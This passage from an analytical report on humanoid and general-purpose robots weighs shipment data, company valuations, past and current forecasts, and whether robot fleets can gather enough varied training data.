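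How customers use the robots matters more. Counterpoint Research found that in the first half of 2026, more than 60% of humanoid shipments were for entertainment and performance or for data production and research. Hindustan Times describes this as a share of "robot shipments", but the figure leaves out industrial arms, mobile warehouse robots and the 34 million consumer robots sold in 2025.

Counterpoint estimated that about 19% of humanoid shipments went to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehousing and logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 humanoids in six months. At the rate the International Federation of Robotics forecasts for 2026, factories would install about 80 industrial robots in that time for each of those humanoids.

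TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) seems to contradict this. It puts shipments for the same period at about 19,100, with more than 70% for industrial and commercial uses. Most likely, "commercial" covers much of what Counterpoint calls entertainment or service. AgiBot's small X2 humanoids, for example, are popular in China's rental market for performances, a use that is both commercial and entertainment.

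Both sources report a move towards practical work. TechNode's industrial and commercial share was only about 50% a year earlier, and Counterpoint's share for manufacturing and warehousing also grew. But the change is smaller than it may look. IDC found that more than 85% of humanoids in 2025 went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Adding Counterpoint's service and guidance robots to its entertainment and research ones gives an equivalent figure of about 80% for early 2026.

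The buyers' motives also make orders hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) cites Morgan Stanley's finding that state-owned enterprises placed many of China's 2025 humanoid orders, which were worth more than 2 billion yuan in total. A state-owned company may buy robots to support an industry its government wants to build. More than 140 companies make humanoids, and the same government has warned of a bubble.

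Some customers buy robots to produce training data, betting that general robots will come. A boom in these sales could continue for years without a general robot arriving. A humanoid in a factory is better evidence of useful work, but it may still do only one task, as Figure's did at BMW. Humanoid shipment figures count robots with a certain type of body, whether or not a general cognitive architecture controls them.

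### Revenue and valuations

Investors value the companies behind general robots far above what those companies earn. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, relays a Bloomberg report from October that Physical Intelligence was seeking at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the company had no revenue yet. It had opened its fine-tuning service to outside developers only two weeks earlier, so neither a lack of revenue nor a high valuation shows whether customers want the models.

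Investors valued Figure at $39 billion in September 2025. The Business Times reported outside estimates of its 2026 revenue in the low tens of millions of dollars, which would make the valuation more than a thousand times a year's sales. Skild AI, which also makes general software for robots, is a partial exception. Investors valued it at $14 billion in January 2026, and it said in September that its annualized revenue had passed $100 million. If that revenue comes mostly from robots at work, it is one of the better signs so far that the industry has made the shift. A firmer judgment would require knowing how many kinds of work the robots do and whether customers set up new kinds themselves.

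The shift has been clearer in how developers make robot skills. Rivière and Denain report that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a pretrained foundation model. The use of robots for general work has spread more slowly among customers than this training method has among developers.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon made a more detailed forecast in his 1999 book *Robot*. He expected four generations of "universal robots", each with a mind comparable to a more capable animal's:

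| Expected date | Comparable mind | New ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Lizard | Many kinds of chore, each with its own program |
| 2020 | Mouse | Learning from success and failure |
| 2030 | Monkey | Trying out actions in a mental model of the world |
| 2040 | Human | Abstract reasoning |

Moravec based the dates on the growth of computing power. Well before 2010, ordinary desktop computers had the power he thought the first generation needed, but most home robots sold in 2010 were vacuum cleaners. His later stages didn't arrive in order either. General AI models can now reason about many abstract problems, while robots still struggle with the chores he expected the lizard-level first generation to do. In 2003, he co-founded Seegrid, whose driverless vehicles have one main function, moving goods around factories and warehouses.

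Groups of experts have also misjudged which skills would come first. In a 2016 survey led by Katja Grace, machine-learning researchers gave robots an even chance of folding laundry as well and as quickly as a shop assistant by about 2022. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain found that robots from Physical Intelligence and Figure took about five times as long as people to fold towels, and that Physical Intelligence's robots took at least ten times as long to fold jeans. The surveyed researchers also expected a two-legged robot to beat people in a five-kilometre street race by about 2028, but humanoids have already outrun people over much longer distances.

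Company founders often miss their own targets. In March 2025, Elon Musk said he hoped Tesla would make about 5,000 of its Optimus humanoids that year. Omdia put Tesla among the companies that shipped between 150 and 500 each, though Tesla may have built others for its own use.

Sceptics have been wrong too. Holson thought some of his household challenges would require a sense of touch. After Physical Intelligence's robots, guided only by cameras, used keys and spread peanut butter, he told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what such simple robots could do.

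### Current forecasts

| Forecaster | Forecast | Main reason | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Gajewski, Pantograph (2026) | A robot that can assemble copies of itself in less than two years | AI can already combine skills once robots have them | Co-founded a robotics company |
| James Wells, Sanctuary AI (May 2026) | Humanoids viable in three to seven years | They don't yet perform well enough | Runs a humanoid maker |
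| Wang Xingxing, Unitree (2026) | A breakthrough like ChatGPT's could take up to ten years | AI models are the main obstacle | Founded a humanoid maker |
| Ken Goldberg, Berkeley (August 2025) | No robots with broad human skills within ten years | Too little data | Co-founded a company that makes parcel-sorting robots |
| Rodney Brooks (January 2026) | Robots' dexterity still far below people's after 2036 | Robots lack human touch | Co-founded a company that makes warehouse carts |
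| 2,778 AI researchers (2023 survey) | Even chance by 2047 that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Varied | Many work on AI |

These forecasts concern different events, so more than one could be right. Humanoids could become viable for a few warehouse jobs in five years and still have clumsy hands in 2036. The survey's answers also depended heavily on the wording. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date for an even chance moved to 2116.

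Gajewski is right that large models supply much of the planning, but assumes that reliable skills will soon follow. According to the Hindustan Times, however, doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years. Reflex, an American robot maker, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. At one bend a second for 20 hours a day, a wire would reach that number in about nine months.

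Brooks has published dated predictions since 2018 and reviews them every year, so his forecasts are easier to check than most. He didn't expect dexterous robot hands to be generally available before 2030, or an affordable robot that could get around almost any American home before 2035. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, agrees with Brooks that touch remains a serious limit. People can find a single grain of sand with their fingertips, and he says no robot hand is that sensitive. Physical Intelligence's results weaken this argument for tasks that cameras can follow, but they don't show that a robot could do tasks that depend on touch, such as finding an earring inside a folded sheet.

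Research firms forecast how many robots will sell, not what they will be able to do. IDC expects more than 510,000 humanoids to ship in 2030, and TechNode gives a similar projection of 500,000. Such firms sell reports to the industry they describe, so they have some reason to predict growth. Even if these forecasts are right, most of the robots could still be limited to one task each.

### Whether fleets will supply the missing data

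Much of the disagreement about dates is about data. Many robot makers hope the robots they sell will gather the 100,000 years of physical experience in Goldberg's estimate. AgiBot has a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" where people teleoperate robots in mock shops and other settings. William Shi, who runs the company's European business, told Hindustan Times that the factory is useful but that selling more robots is the better long-term solution.

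A large fleet could reach that total. Ten thousand robots working round the clock would record 100,000 years of experience in ten years. Counterpoint expects companies to ship about 50,000 humanoids in 2026, and a fleet of that size would need only two years. An unnamed Californian robotics executive claims that 10,000 robots could gather data much faster than YouTube adds videos. That seems too optimistic. People upload roughly 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or 720,000 hours a day. Ten thousand robots can work at most 240,000 hours a day, so each would need three cameras running constantly to keep up.

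A stronger objection is that most of those hours would repeat one another. Figure's robots at BMW loaded three parts at a time about 30,000 times. Data from that work would help the next robot load sheet metal but would hardly help it make a bed. Asimov, a San Francisco company that sends cleaners wearing sensors into people's homes, cleans a home free for the first three hours and charges at least $10 an hour for later visits, which also suggests that repetition makes data less valuable. In simulations, Korniak and colleagues likewise found that varied practice helped most with new tasks.

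Fleets are also hard to start, because customers won't buy many robots until they are useful, and robot makers say they need data from working robots to make them useful. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to build robots that do one job well, selling them, and learning from their work. Amazon's stowing robots and Waymo's cars already collect data this way. On this view, companies will eventually use specialised machines to pay for general ones, although each fleet mainly records its own job.

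Simulation could reduce the need for fleets. A simulated robot can practise a movement millions of times, but Jim Fan, who directs robotics at Nvidia, compares the result to a blind gymnast whose routine is impressive until something unexpected gets in the way. World models, which generate realistic scenes for a robot to practise in, can add some surprises but do poorly with situations missing from their own training data. Wang argued in 2025 that the industry worries too much about data and too little about model design. If he is right, a better-designed model could learn from far less data than Goldberg's 100,000 years.

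Brooks thinks the kind of recordings most companies collect wouldn't be enough at any scale, because a video of someone buttoning a shirt doesn't capture the forces on their fingertips. Adding more robots might fix that, but only if they have good touch sensors.

The hopeful view needs only a modest version of the argument to hold for the hotel. A company with robots in a few hundred hotels would encounter thousands of different rooms, stains and forgotten belongings. Its robots could learn a great deal about cleaning rooms from that variety, but the hotels would have to agree to let the company record what guests leave behind.
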